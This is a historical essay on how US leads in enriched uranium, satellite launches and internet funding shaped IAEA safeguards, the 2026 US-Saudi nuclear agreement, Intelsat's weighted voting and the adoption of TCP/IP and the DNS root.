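From 1961 to 1963, officials in the Kennedy administration argued about how hard to push buyers to accept the transfer to IAEA inspection. They could use the United States' position as a supplier to coerce buyers, but they generally preferred persuasion because many buyers had misgivings about IAEA inspection. The United States was still the only Western source of enriched uranium, so it had more power to coerce than it was willing to use. A buyer that felt bullied could turn to natural-uranium reactors, and the United States also wanted the votes and goodwill of the same governments. Persuasion was slow,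 but American customers gradually accepted the transfer.

### Wider coverage and narrower access

In 1965 the agency adopted a fuller system that covered reactors of any size, and it later added reprocessing and fuel plants. This expansion depended partly on a change in Soviet policy. The Soviet Union had joined India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards, but in about 1963 it began to support safeguards. It had probably become more worried about other countries' bombs, above all a West German one, and it had fallen out with China after helping the Chinese nuclear programme.

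Agreement between the two superpowers made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty. The Arms Control Association's history describes the treaty as a refined and negotiated version of Atoms for Peace. American officials had not planned this, and in the 1950s they saw IAEA safeguards as a "holding operation" until the great powers agreed to disarm.

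The treaty made the American lead much less important. Buyers had to accept American conditions only as long as they needed American supplies, but a country that signed the treaty had to accept inspection even if it bought everything from France or built it at home.

In return, the inspectors lost some of their rights. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried about the cost of inspections and the loss of commercial secrets, and they had bargaining power because the treaty would mean little without them. Article XII had provided for access to all places at all times, but the model safeguards agreement of 1971 (INFCIRC/153) limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in facilities that the government has declared, and caps the number of days inspectors can spend there.

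Euratom kept its special position. The treaty allows states to conclude safeguards agreements together. Under a 1973 agreement, Euratom's inspectors continued to check member states while the IAEA verified the results.

| Date | Rules | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| From 1955 | American bilateral agreements | Items the United States supplied and the material made with them |
| 1961 | First IAEA document | Smaller reactors in agency projects, or where governments asked |
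| 1965 | Second IAEA system | Reactors of any size, later also reprocessing and fuel plants |
| 1971 | INFCIRC/153, for treaty members | All declared nuclear material in a country, at agreed points |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol, voluntary | Undeclared sites as well, and some sites with no nuclear material |

The Additional Protocol restored some of the access that inspectors had lost under INFCIRC/153. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq had found a large weapons programme that the agency had missed on its routine visits to declared sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, 144 of the treaty's 190 members had signed a protocol by late 2014, and 124 had one in force.

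The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. By then European and Russian enrichment plants were competing with American ones, so the countries that extended the treaty needed American fuel far less than the original members had.

### Did the conditions work?

India posed the most serious challenge to the safeguards system. In February 1955 the United States sold it 10 tons of heavy water for the Cirus research reactor, which Canada was helping to build. The Americans were so keen on the contract that they offered the heavy water about four years before the reactor was finished. Both suppliers obtained a promise of peaceful use but no right to inspect. India used plutonium from Cirus in its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion.

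The terms were stricter for India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, had turned down a standard American research reactor and asked for a power reactor without the "onerous" safeguards, but American officials insisted on them. In 1963 India accepted inspections at Tarapur, which the Americans built and largely financed. The Tarapur reactors needed enriched uranium, and the United States was the only Western country that could sell it to India, whereas Cirus ran on natural uranium that India could produce itself. In both cases the Americans had a strong need to compete with the Soviet Union for India's friendship, so the difference in fuel probably explains much of the difference in terms.

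The Arms Control Association's history acknowledges that Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of nuclear technology, and that Israel, India and Pakistan diverted American help to military uses. It attributes this to lax enforcement of American rules, laxer rules elsewhere and an IAEA system looser than its designers had intended. But it argues that the same safeguards and norms also helped to detect and stop weapons efforts in Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan. The number of nuclear-armed states has stayed in single digits, despite forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s of rapid spread.

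It is hard to say how much of this restraint the safeguards caused. South Korea and Taiwan also depended on the United States for their defence, and American pressure might have been enough without the IAEA. The Congressional Research Service notes that no country with comprehensive safeguards and a good record with the agency has used declared facilities to make material for weapons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as the Service acknowledges, a government that wanted a bomb would use secret facilities.

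Ozga finds that the compromises weakened the system in the ways that analysts of the Baruch era had predicted. Those analysts had rejected national programmes under international inspection as too weak. The countries that later built such a system knew its faults but thought an imperfect system was better than none. The comparison with the Baruch Plan supports their choice, because that stricter proposal secured no agreement.

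### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

After the Indian test, the United States led other exporters in forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for nuclear exports, in 1975. The group now has 48 members. It succeeded where the common front of the 1950s had struggled, probably because the test had shown every supplier the danger and the Non-Proliferation Treaty already provided a shared standard. Since the 1970s, its members have informally agreed not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries outside the group.

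Congress went further on its own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required a buyer to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, not only on American supplies. It also required American consent before the buyer enriched or reprocessed American material, and gave the United States the right to demand its exports back if the buyer conducted a nuclear test. The Suppliers Group did not make safeguards on all material a general condition of supply until 1992, so for 14 years a country that disliked the American rule could try another seller.

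The United States also weakened the rules when they conflicted with its other goals. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt it and concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement with it. Varnum reports in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation* that the decision drew strong international criticism for undermining standards the United States had championed for decades.

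### Less to sell, and more to ask for

By 2014 the American share of world enrichment capacity had fallen to 7 percent, and the only enrichment plant operating in the United States belonged to Urenco, a European consortium. General Electric and Westinghouse supplied about three dozen reactors directly to foreign utilities from the 1960s through the 1980s, but only about ten in the following two decades. American nuclear exports stayed fairly steady from the mid-1990s while world nuclear trade grew, so the American share dropped sharply.

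The sales contributed to the decline. American companies usually licensed their designs to foreign manufacturers, who gradually took over the work. French and Japanese firms that began as partners became independent suppliers. By 2014, seven countries exported reactors.

American demands kept growing for a while. In a 2009 agreement the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and many members of Congress wanted to require this "gold standard" of other buyers. In Varnum's account, critics said that buyers would go to Russia or France, which asked for less, and that the United States would lose what influence it had. Supporters replied that countries valued American approval as well as American reactors, and that similar warnings about the 1978 law had proved wrong, since many countries signed agreements after it.

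That comparison is only partly reassuring, because American industry was much stronger in 1978. Varnum's research in Turkey also suggests that the outcome depends on the buyer. Turkey badly wanted the agreement that took effect in 2008, and had to tighten its export controls before the Americans would put it into force. But Varnum concludes that it would have refused to renounce enrichment. Taiwan had no good alternative to American cooperation and would probably have agreed. The United States has also had little success imposing its stricter terms on other suppliers. In 2004 it proposed a ban on all new transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and developing countries resisted strongly. In 2011 the Suppliers Group settled on a list of conditions that included an Additional Protocol or an alternative that seems written to suit Argentina and Brazil.

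In 2020, Nephew, a former State Department official, recommended that the United States stop insisting on a permanent legal ban on enrichment and rely more on better access for inspectors, because a country can revoke a promise not to enrich.

### The Saudi agreement

The United States has since accepted much less from Saudi Arabia. The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement and a separate safeguards agreement in July 2026, as World Nuclear News reported in *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (2026). They had negotiated on and off for more than a decade. The cooperation agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, and it opens a path to enriching uranium up to 20 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Two side letters remain classified. Enrichment would depend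 on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense, and Americans might build and run the plant.

The safeguards agreement gives the IAEA extra access, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. Unlike the Additional Protocol, it would not let inspectors visit undeclared sites to follow up evidence of secret work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Trump administration says the arrangement is an adequate substitute. Saudi Arabia has threatened to build nuclear weapons if Iran does, which makes the missing access more serious. The deal also relaxes the demand on enrichment without obtaining the stronger inspections that Nephew proposed in exchange.

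The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says the United States has never provided enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, and warns that other buyers will now ask the United States and its competitors for the same terms. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports the argument for the deal, which is that a 30-year partnership would bring American companies business and give the United States more influence over the Saudi programme than if another supplier built the reactors. It also reports that President Trump has made cooperation conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the agreements that normalised relations between Israel and several Arab states, although the agreement's text contains no such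 condition.

Trump sent the agreement to Congress in August, which began a 90-day review. In October, Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution to block it, which both houses would have to pass. On 1 December they expected a Senate vote within days, according to *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026). AGSI expected the deal to take effect later in December, though the Democrats won both houses in November's elections and the new Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

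The agreement may also affect the gold standard. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates obtained a clause that lets it ask for renegotiation if the United States gives another country in the region more favourable terms, and the Saudi path to enrichment appears to meet that condition.

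## Intelsat and American terms for satellite communications

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and ran the first worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television. When the United States and its allies founded it in 1964, the United States took 61 percent of the votes and an American company managed the satellites. In return, the members agreed to consider new terms in 1969. This was a firmer promise than the United Arab Emirates has in its nuclear agreement, which it can ask to reopen only if a neighbour gets better terms. Intelsat's new terms took effect in 1973 and ended American control.

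### Six satellites and a monopoly of rockets

By 1964 six American communications satellites had worked in orbit, according to *Communications Satellites*, Whalen's short history for NASA. No other country had launched one. In February 1964 American officials assessed the lead in a position paper, which appears in the State Department's document collection *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*. They presumed that the Soviet Union could follow quickly, but thought European countries were at best several years from launching a communications satellite on their own rockets and many years from a system that could compete.

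The American lead in satellites was therefore modest, at least over the Soviet Union, but in the West only the United States had the rockets to launch them. This was more like its hold on enriched uranium than Marconi's lead in wireless sets. Satellites were also commercially valuable. The first commercial one, Early Bird, had almost ten times the capacity of the undersea telephone cables at about a tenth of the price.

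### Why Washington shared the system

In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all American international calls, told regulators that it wanted to build its own satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history written to support a similar body for advanced AI, explains why the Kennedy administration disliked the idea. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so a system needs dozens of them and expensive ground stations. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, where the administration was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and the administration wanted a quick success.

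In 1962, Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone companies and other carriers could buy half the shares, and the public could buy the other half. The President appointed three of the 15 directors.

The United States also needed other governments' consent, much as Marconi's company had needed permission for its coast stations. This was because a satellite call requires a ground station at each end, and because the International Telecommunication Union, where each country had one vote, allocated the radio frequencies.

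Historians disagree about American motives. Siddiqi (2025), in *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, reviews a history that takes fairly seriously the American wish to win over people in poorer countries. He finds this too generous, and suggests that Washington may have offered those countries small benefits in the hope of getting legal rules that would keep the United States dominant for decades. His view is supported by the fact that American officials kept the talks out of the United Nations, partly because they expected developing countries to insist on one vote each.

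### Europe negotiates as a bloc

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that their technology was not good enough to make the threat credible. They could still rely on undersea cables, which already met their needs. Forethought reports that the American government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it would prefer satellites to new cables wherever either would work. This made Europe's best alternative less valuable, which fits Gruber's account of how leaders change followers' alternatives.

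The Europeans' main asset was unity. COMSAT wanted to negotiate with one country at a time, but gave way after the European governments replied in March 1964 that they were "determined to negotiate in common". The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

The Europeans could also refuse some American wishes. The US Defense Department wanted to reserve about half the capacity of the new system for military and other government communications. The European governments called this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria said they could not take part in such a system. American advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson that the plan would make talk of a peaceful global network look hypocritical, and a congressional committee chairman opposed it on military grounds. The United States eventually built a separate military system.

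American officials met a Soviet delegation in Geneva in June 1964, a date they had chosen so that talks with the Europeans would already be well advanced. The Soviet delegates objected to an American majority calculated from telephone traffic, with little regard for television. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

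### The interim agreements

The founders signed two linked agreements on 20 August 1964, one between governments and one between the bodies that would invest, such as post offices and COMSAT. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) contains the full text. Each investor's quota set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes on the governing committee. The quotas were based on estimates of each country's international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

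COMSAT had 61 percent and Western Europe 30.5, including 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2.0) had the rest. Weighted voting suited the larger European countries too. According to the notes to *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (Slotten, 2015), Britain took the International Monetary Fund as its model.

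When new members joined, every founder's quota shrank in proportion, but newcomers together could never hold more than 17 percent. The American share therefore could not fall below 83 percent of its initial 61 percent, or about 50.6 percent. Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1 percent and a floor of 50.5 percent. The first figure is probably an error, because 83 percent of 60.1 is less than 50.

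As manager, COMSAT also recommended which satellites to buy, drew up the budgets, chose the contractors and signed the contracts, although the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. Members paid their share of what COMSAT had already spent and accepted the contracts it had already made. COMSAT therefore prepared nearly every proposal that came to a vote, and it held 61 percent of the votes.

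### How a vote worked

Ordinary matters needed only a simple majority, so COMSAT could win alone if members with another 8.5 votes attended. On fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5. With COMSAT at 61, that meant 73.5 votes. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for some of these matters, but only where they concerned the first satellites and the basic global network.

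Suppose the committee is choosing the satellite for the global network, and COMSAT proposes one that stays above a fixed point on the equator.

| Members in favour | Votes | First 60 days (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
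| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

COMSAT could block any proposal for a different satellite, because all the other members together had only 39 votes. But it needed votes from other members to pass its own proposals. A united Europe could delay these for 60 days, after which COMSAT needed 8.5 votes from other members. The three countries that the Americans had brought in as a counterweight to Europe had exactly that many, while Britain's votes alone would have left COMSAT a tenth of a vote short. On decisions about later generations of satellites, COMSAT still needed 12.5 votes after the 60 days, so a united Europe could keep blocking them.

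The exact match ended when any newcomer joined, because that reduced the three countries' combined share below 8.5. With newcomers at their 17 percent limit, it would have been about 7.1. COMSAT would then have needed at least one more supporter. In practice the committee took most decisions unanimously, but members probably knew how a vote would end, so unanimity is a poor measure of how far they agreed.

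### The promise to renegotiate

State Department officials understood that their bargaining power might peak in the first years. They also expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation, perhaps as "the price" of letting COMSAT manage the interim one. Article IX of the agreement gave those assurances. It required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. The members aimed to have new terms in force by 1 January 1970, and those terms had to give every member a chance to help decide general policy.

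The example from the first section shows why a leader might accept such a clause. The leader earned 3 a year if the follower joined its system and 1 if they stayed apart, so it would lose 2 for each year spent arguing over permanent terms. If it instead signed at once and promised terms worth 2.5 a year from the sixth year on, it would lose 0.5 a year from then on, and four years of the weaker terms would equal the loss from one year of delay. If the leader expects its lead to shrink, it may have to concede that 0.5 later anyway.

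The clause gave the follower only weak protection, because it obliged the members to hold talks but set no date for the interim terms to expire. Those terms stayed in force until the members replaced them, so a slow negotiation favoured the United States. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late.

### Conditions on launches

Meanwhile the United States restricted access to its rockets and satellite technology to protect the single global system. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965) recorded President Johnson's approval of a policy on helping other countries build communications satellites. Under a 1967 revision, agencies could refuse to supply satellites, rockets, detailed drawings or launches if they concluded that the buyer would use them in ways inconsistent with the single system, even if the buyer said otherwise. Ground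 stations were exempt, which made sense because each new one brought Intelsat more traffic.

France and West Germany tested the policy in 1968, when they asked NASA to launch Symphonie, their joint communications satellite. NASA offered to do so for a fee if the two sides could agree that the project was experimental. The project's directors took this as a refusal to launch any commercial successor, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission also calls it a refusal. In 1974, after Europe's own rocket had failed, the two governments accepted the condition to get an American launch.

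European governments had already approved a new rocket, Ariane, in July 1973. Historians generally agree that the American launch policy influenced that decision, though France also had other reasons for wanting independence from American technology. Ariane later won most of the world's commercial launches. The condition helped delay European competition in satellites for a few years, but it probably also helped end the American monopoly on launchers.

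### The permanent agreement

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969 and made little progress until Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970. Members settled the text in May 1971 and opened it for signature that August. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) changed three of the main American terms.

The first was the vote. Shares now depended on actual use of the satellites, but no member of the new Board of Governors could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. An important decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes. With 40 percent, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three other governors to block approval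 by the second route. It therefore lost the veto it had held alone since 1964. To pass a proposal, it needed at least three other governors with about 27 percent of the votes between them.

The second was management. COMSAT kept a management contract for six years, until early 1979, but an international director general was to take charge by the end of 1976. The third was the ban on separate systems. A member that wanted its own international satellites now had to consult the Assembly of Parties, where each country had one vote, and show that the satellites were technically compatible and would not cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". The assembly could only make recommendations, although the United States had wanted them to bind members.

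The United States won back part of this last concession by setting a condition on launches. In September 1971 it told the Europeans that it would launch a regional system if Intelsat's members approved it by a two-thirds majority. Intelsat's recommendation was voluntary under the treaty, but this condition made it nearly binding on anyone who needed an American launcher.

European bargaining power had grown since 1964, but this alone probably doesn't explain the concessions. According to a European Space Agency history, the United States still controlled communications satellite technology at the start of the 1970s. Symphonie had not flown, and Ariane did not exist. Because of the clause, the Americans had to defend their position before a conference of all the members, when they could otherwise have waited for the Europeans to produce a working alternative. More than 60 countries had joined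 by the end of the 1960s, according to Slotten's university, Otago. Krasner's finding that terms follow shifts in power therefore fits this case only partly, because the terms changed before the United States had lost most of its technical lead.

### Competition and privatisation

Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, followed by the United States in 1974 and Indonesia in 1976. European countries set up their own organisation, Eutelsat, provisionally in 1977 and permanently in 1982. Pan American Satellite, a private company, began competing for international traffic in 1986. The Soviet alternative, Intersputnik, was founded in 1971 but remained small.

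Fibre-optic cables did more damage, because the first transatlantic one, in 1988, ended the price advantage that satellites had held since Early Bird. A transatlantic cable could carry 138 conversations at once in 1960, and a fibre cable 1.6 million by the late 1990s, according to *Global Telecommunications Rules* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Intelsat's rules made it harder to survive the competition because they required it to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. When rivals forced it to cut prices on busy routes between rich countries, it had to cut them for poor countries too. Rich members lost interest in the arrangement, and the end of the Cold War left the United States with much less reason to support it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

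### How long the American terms lasted

Forethought interprets the history as the United States trading long-term influence for speed and control of the early decisions. The dates fit this interpretation. Intelsat's founders signed two years after the Communications Satellite Act, Early Bird launched eight months later, and the network covered the world in July 1969, days before the first moon landing. The United States held a voting majority for eight and a half years, and COMSAT managed the network for less than fifteen.

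But the terms may have sped up the system less than this suggests. COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before the agreement existed, and Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan already had ground stations. It still needed partners to send calls through the system and share the cost. The most important early decision was to use satellites in fixed positions, which made it cheaper to serve poor countries. COMSAT also had commercial reasons to prefer them, so it might have made the same choice with fewer votes.

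Another reading is that the system mattered more than who controlled it. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite traffic for over a decade, and governments continued to own it for 28 years after the American majority ended. A country with one approved ground station could reach every other country that had one, which helps to explain both. The monopoly did not last as long as the organisation. The 1971 agreement still aimed for a single global system, but it also included a procedure for members to leave it.

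Under the interim terms, the United States supplied 52 percent of Intelsat's capital by 1972, but American companies received 92 percent of its spending. The agreement promised members contracts roughly in proportion to their quotas, but only if their bids matched the best on quality, price and delivery, which few European firms could yet do.

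## Internet protocols and the control of names and addresses

The internet began as a US Defense Department research project and spread without a founding treaty like Intelsat's. American researchers wrote its technical rules, TCP/IP, which became the world's default in the early 1990s even though many governments, including the American one, had officially chosen a rival set. The US government also had the final say over the internet's central directory of names until it gave up that power in 2016.

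### What TCP/IP does

In the 1970s each large computer maker sold its own networking system, and machines on different systems usually could not exchange data. In 1974 the American researchers Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published a way to join such networks. The sending computer cuts a message into small blocks called packets and labels each one with the numerical address of its destination, in the format of the Internet Protocol (IP). Machines that connect the networks read the address and pass the packet on, and packets from the same message may travel by different routes. The receiving computer follows the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) to put the packets back in order and request any that are missing.

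The internet protocols leave most tasks to the computers at each end, so the networks in between only have to forward packets. Because these networks do not have to read a packet's contents or guarantee its delivery, almost any network can join, and a user can start a new service without asking the operators. Telephone companies preferred "virtual circuits", in which the network itself opens a path for each exchange and checks that the data arrives. This resembled a telephone call and kept the telephone company, usually a state monopoly outside the United States, in control of the service.

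The ideas behind the internet came from Europe as well as the United States. Russell (2013) recounts in *The Internet That Wasn't* that Donald Davies in Britain and Paul Baran in the United States invented packet switching independently, and that Cerf and Kahn drew on the work of Louis Pouzin, who ran the French network Cyclades. The French government withdrew Cyclades' funding between 1975 and 1978, after Pouzin had publicly attacked the telephone monopolies. The American network, ARPANET, had been running since 1969 and kept its funding.

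### OSI, the official choice

In 1975 Cerf and Pouzin submitted a protocol to the ITU's committee on telephone standards on behalf of an international group of researchers. The telephone engineers who dominated the committee rejected it as too risky and untested, and the next year they published a standard that used virtual circuits. Cerf gave up on international committees and joined ARPA, the Defense Department agency that had created the ARPANET. There he and Kahn developed TCP/IP within a small circle of contractors.

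His former European colleagues concluded that the Americans were committed to TCP and took their case to ISO, according to History of Computer Communications' *Open System Interconnection (OSI) 1975*. In 1977 the British computer industry proposed a new ISO committee, with American and French support, and an American, Charles Bachman, chaired it. The committee's project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), aimed to free users from IBM and the telephone monopolies. Because Americans also backed OSI, the contest between it and TCP was only partly one between Europe and America.

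OSI divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to email at the top, and the committees wrote separate standards for each layer. Every standard went through four stages of drafting. The hundreds of engineers at the meetings argued even over whether to write "you will comply" or "you should comply". IBM's delegates exploited the disagreements among the others and, in the words of one American participant, "played them like a violin". When computer specialists and telephone engineers could not agree on virtual circuits, they put both designs into the standard.

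The compromises made OSI hard to build. Maathuis and Smit (2003), in *The Battle Between Standards*, report that the committee for the layer that carries data from end to end settled on five versions of it. A trade magazine estimated in 1987 that a full test of one product for that layer would need 100 million scenarios.

The US government supported OSI and TCP/IP at the same time. In 1985 a National Research Council committee advised the Defense Department to adopt an OSI protocol alongside TCP at once and eventually to use only OSI. The department accepted this in principle, but nobody yet sold the products it needed (History of Computer Communications, *The Department of Defense*). In 1988 the Commerce Department issued a mandate for OSI in government purchasing, which became compulsory on 15 August 1990 (Nightingale 1991, *GOSIP Conformance and Interoperation Testing and Registration*).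 It covered all new networking products and major upgrades (*GOSIP Overview*). The European Commission and most European governments also favoured OSI, and Landweber (2015) recalls in *Untold Internet* that they would not fund research on the internet.

### How TCP/IP spread

On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. *Negotiating Internet Governance* (Radu, 2019) puts the number of computers involved at 400. ARPA could set the terms because it paid for the network, whereas a technological leader can hardly order the rest of the world to change standards.

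ARPA also paid programmers to write TCP/IP into operating systems that people already used. The most important was Unix, which universities liked because they could study and alter its code. In August 1983, the University of California, Berkeley, released a version that included TCP/IP, so a computer science department that installed it got the internet's protocols without having to choose them.

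From 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American academic research, required any university that took its money for an internet connection to use TCP/IP and give access to all qualified users. The NSF spent $200 million on its own network, NSFNET, between 1986 and 1995. According to Communications of the ACM, it paid for eight regional networks to serve about 4,000 American universities, and for links to research networks abroad. Foreign researchers therefore had a growing American network to join while they waited for OSI.

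Companies also took up TCP/IP. In August 1986 Dan Lynch, a consultant who had helped manage the 1983 switch to TCP/IP, brought its designers together with 65 equipment makers. A year later he could list more than 140 companies that were selling or developing TCP/IP products. One marketing manager contrasted OSI, which had large budgets but no products, with TCP/IP, which had five or six times as many customers and suppliers and only "Dan Lynch and his answering machine" to promote it.

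The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which still writes the internet's standards, grew from 21 people at its first meeting in January 1986 to about 100 at each meeting in 1988. Its engineers publish proposals for free and judge them largely by whether they work, a method that has since inspired the designers of protocols for AI agents. David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology summed up the method in a 1992 speech as "rough consensus and running code" (quoted in Russell, 2014, *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*).

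The OSI mandates came too late. In the networks of multinational companies, TCP/IP products carried an estimated 15 percent of traffic in 1989 and OSI products 2 percent, while proprietary systems presumably carried most of the rest. By 1991 the estimates were 18 and 4 percent. In Europe, researchers asked their networks for TCP/IP because it was cheap and already worked, and some British users quietly broke an OSI-only rule. The American mandate governed what agencies bought but did not require them to use OSI. European governments stopped insisting on OSI in 1994, and in May 1995 the United States removed the requirement that its agencies specify OSI protocols. The official notice is NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications* (1995).

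### A head start or a better design

Maathuis and Smit compared the judgments of technical writers from the late 1980s and early 1990s to try to establish whether TCP/IP won on its merits or because it came first. Experts rated OSI's file transfer more highly and thought TCP/IP weak on security, but TCP/IP was free, available and proven. Maathuis and Smit found no evidence that users had chosen a standard they knew to be worse.

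However, their method cannot separate merit from a head start. Some merits they count, such as the large number of experienced technicians, existed because TCP/IP had been in use for years. They quote the US government's standards agency, which wrote in 1994 that things might have gone quite differently if competitively priced OSI products had been widely available before the internet became entrenched. Chiappa (2013), an engineer who was there, also says in *OSI*, a comment on Russell's article, that the early lead in users mattered a great deal.

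"Openness" is an incomplete explanation because it can describe either who may design a standard or who may use it. Anyone with an interest could help design OSI, and Russell argues that this caused its failure. The early designers of TCP/IP were a closed group. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) includes a mailing-list discussion that recalls Russell's point that they had only one customer to satisfy, the Defense Department. But anyone could use what they produced. A company could install TCP/IP for free, whereas ISO sold individual paper copies of the OSI standards. An engineer at IBM France told Russell that OSI was more complete but expensive, and asked which the head of a company's computing department would choose.

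The American lead therefore came mainly from public money and had little to do with secret knowledge. That money paid for more than a decade of work without requiring early profits or foreign approval. Abbate's *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet* (2001) helps explain why private firms did not do the same. Computer makers, mostly American, and telephone carriers, mostly foreign, were competing to sell their own networks, and none of them prevailed. If a European government had kept funding a network like Cyclades, it might have had more influence over the result.

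By the test in the first section, American influence was large, because without American funding most other states would have adopted OSI. But the US government did not plan this outcome, since its Commerce Department was ordering agencies to buy OSI products. The internet's commercial benefits still went largely to American industry, according to Landweber, who founded one of the early university networks and so is hardly neutral. He also says that Europe and others wasted billions on OSI.

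The default protocol has been hard to change, even for the people who wrote it. In 1992 the internet's leaders suggested borrowing an OSI protocol because addresses were running short. Hundreds of engineers protested and removed the leaders from their posts. By 1996 the engineers had defined their own replacement, IP version 6. In 2013 it carried about 1 percent of internet traffic, because a network that adopted it early gained little until others did too.

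### Why names need a single root

Computers find each other by number, but people use names. In the 1970s a single file listed the name and number of every computer on the ARPANET, and each computer kept a copy. When the network grew too large for this, Paul Mockapetris, Jon Postel and Craig Partridge replaced the file in 1983 with the domain name system, which divides the list among many organisations.

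Suppose someone types www.example.fr. The user's computer, or a server acting for it, first asks a root server which machines handle names ending in .fr. It then asks one of those machines about example.fr, and the reply directs it to the website's numerical address. The root file is short because it lists only the endings, such as .com and .fr, and the machines responsible for each. Whoever edits it decides which endings exist and who runs them.

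Anyone can publish a rival root file, but the same name might then lead to different websites, depending on which file a computer used. A rival root is worth little until nearly everybody moves to it, and this network effect protects whoever controls the original root. That control is limited, because deleting .fr from the original file would remove French websites' usual names but leave their computers' numeric addresses and physical connections intact.

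Until 1998 the main authority was Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who worked under US government contracts. He assigned numbers, maintained the lists and edited the internet's technical documents. When countries needed their own domain endings, he used an existing ISO list of country codes because, he wrote, his office was "not in the business of deciding what is and what is not a country".

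### Postel's test

By the mid-1990s domain names had become valuable. Network Solutions registered them under a contract with the NSF, began charging for them in 1995, and ran the master root server that the other 12 copied. Many engineers resented its monopoly. In 1997 Postel and others backed a plan for new domain endings and competing sellers, to be run from Geneva with the ITU's involvement. The US government intervened with its own plan and published a draft, the Green Paper, on 30 January 1998.

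That same month, Postel asked the operators of other root servers to copy the file from his machine instead of Network Solutions. The Internet Hall of Fame says he redirected eight servers, while Tech Monitor reported five at the time. According to another Tech Monitor report, the test began on 23 January without the knowledge of the government or Network Solutions. Users noticed nothing because the two files were the same.

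In a statement reproduced in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked*, Postel pointed out that the government's draft proposed to transfer the root to a new organisation, and described his action as a test for such a change. Becky Burr of the Commerce Department told the Associated Press that officials were "very concerned", according to *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (2003). Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on the internet, telephoned Postel and, according to a later recollection in the mailing-list thread *Jon Postel's papers*, told him to put the servers back or he would never work on the internet again. The wording of the threat may have been embellished, but Postel did reverse the change.

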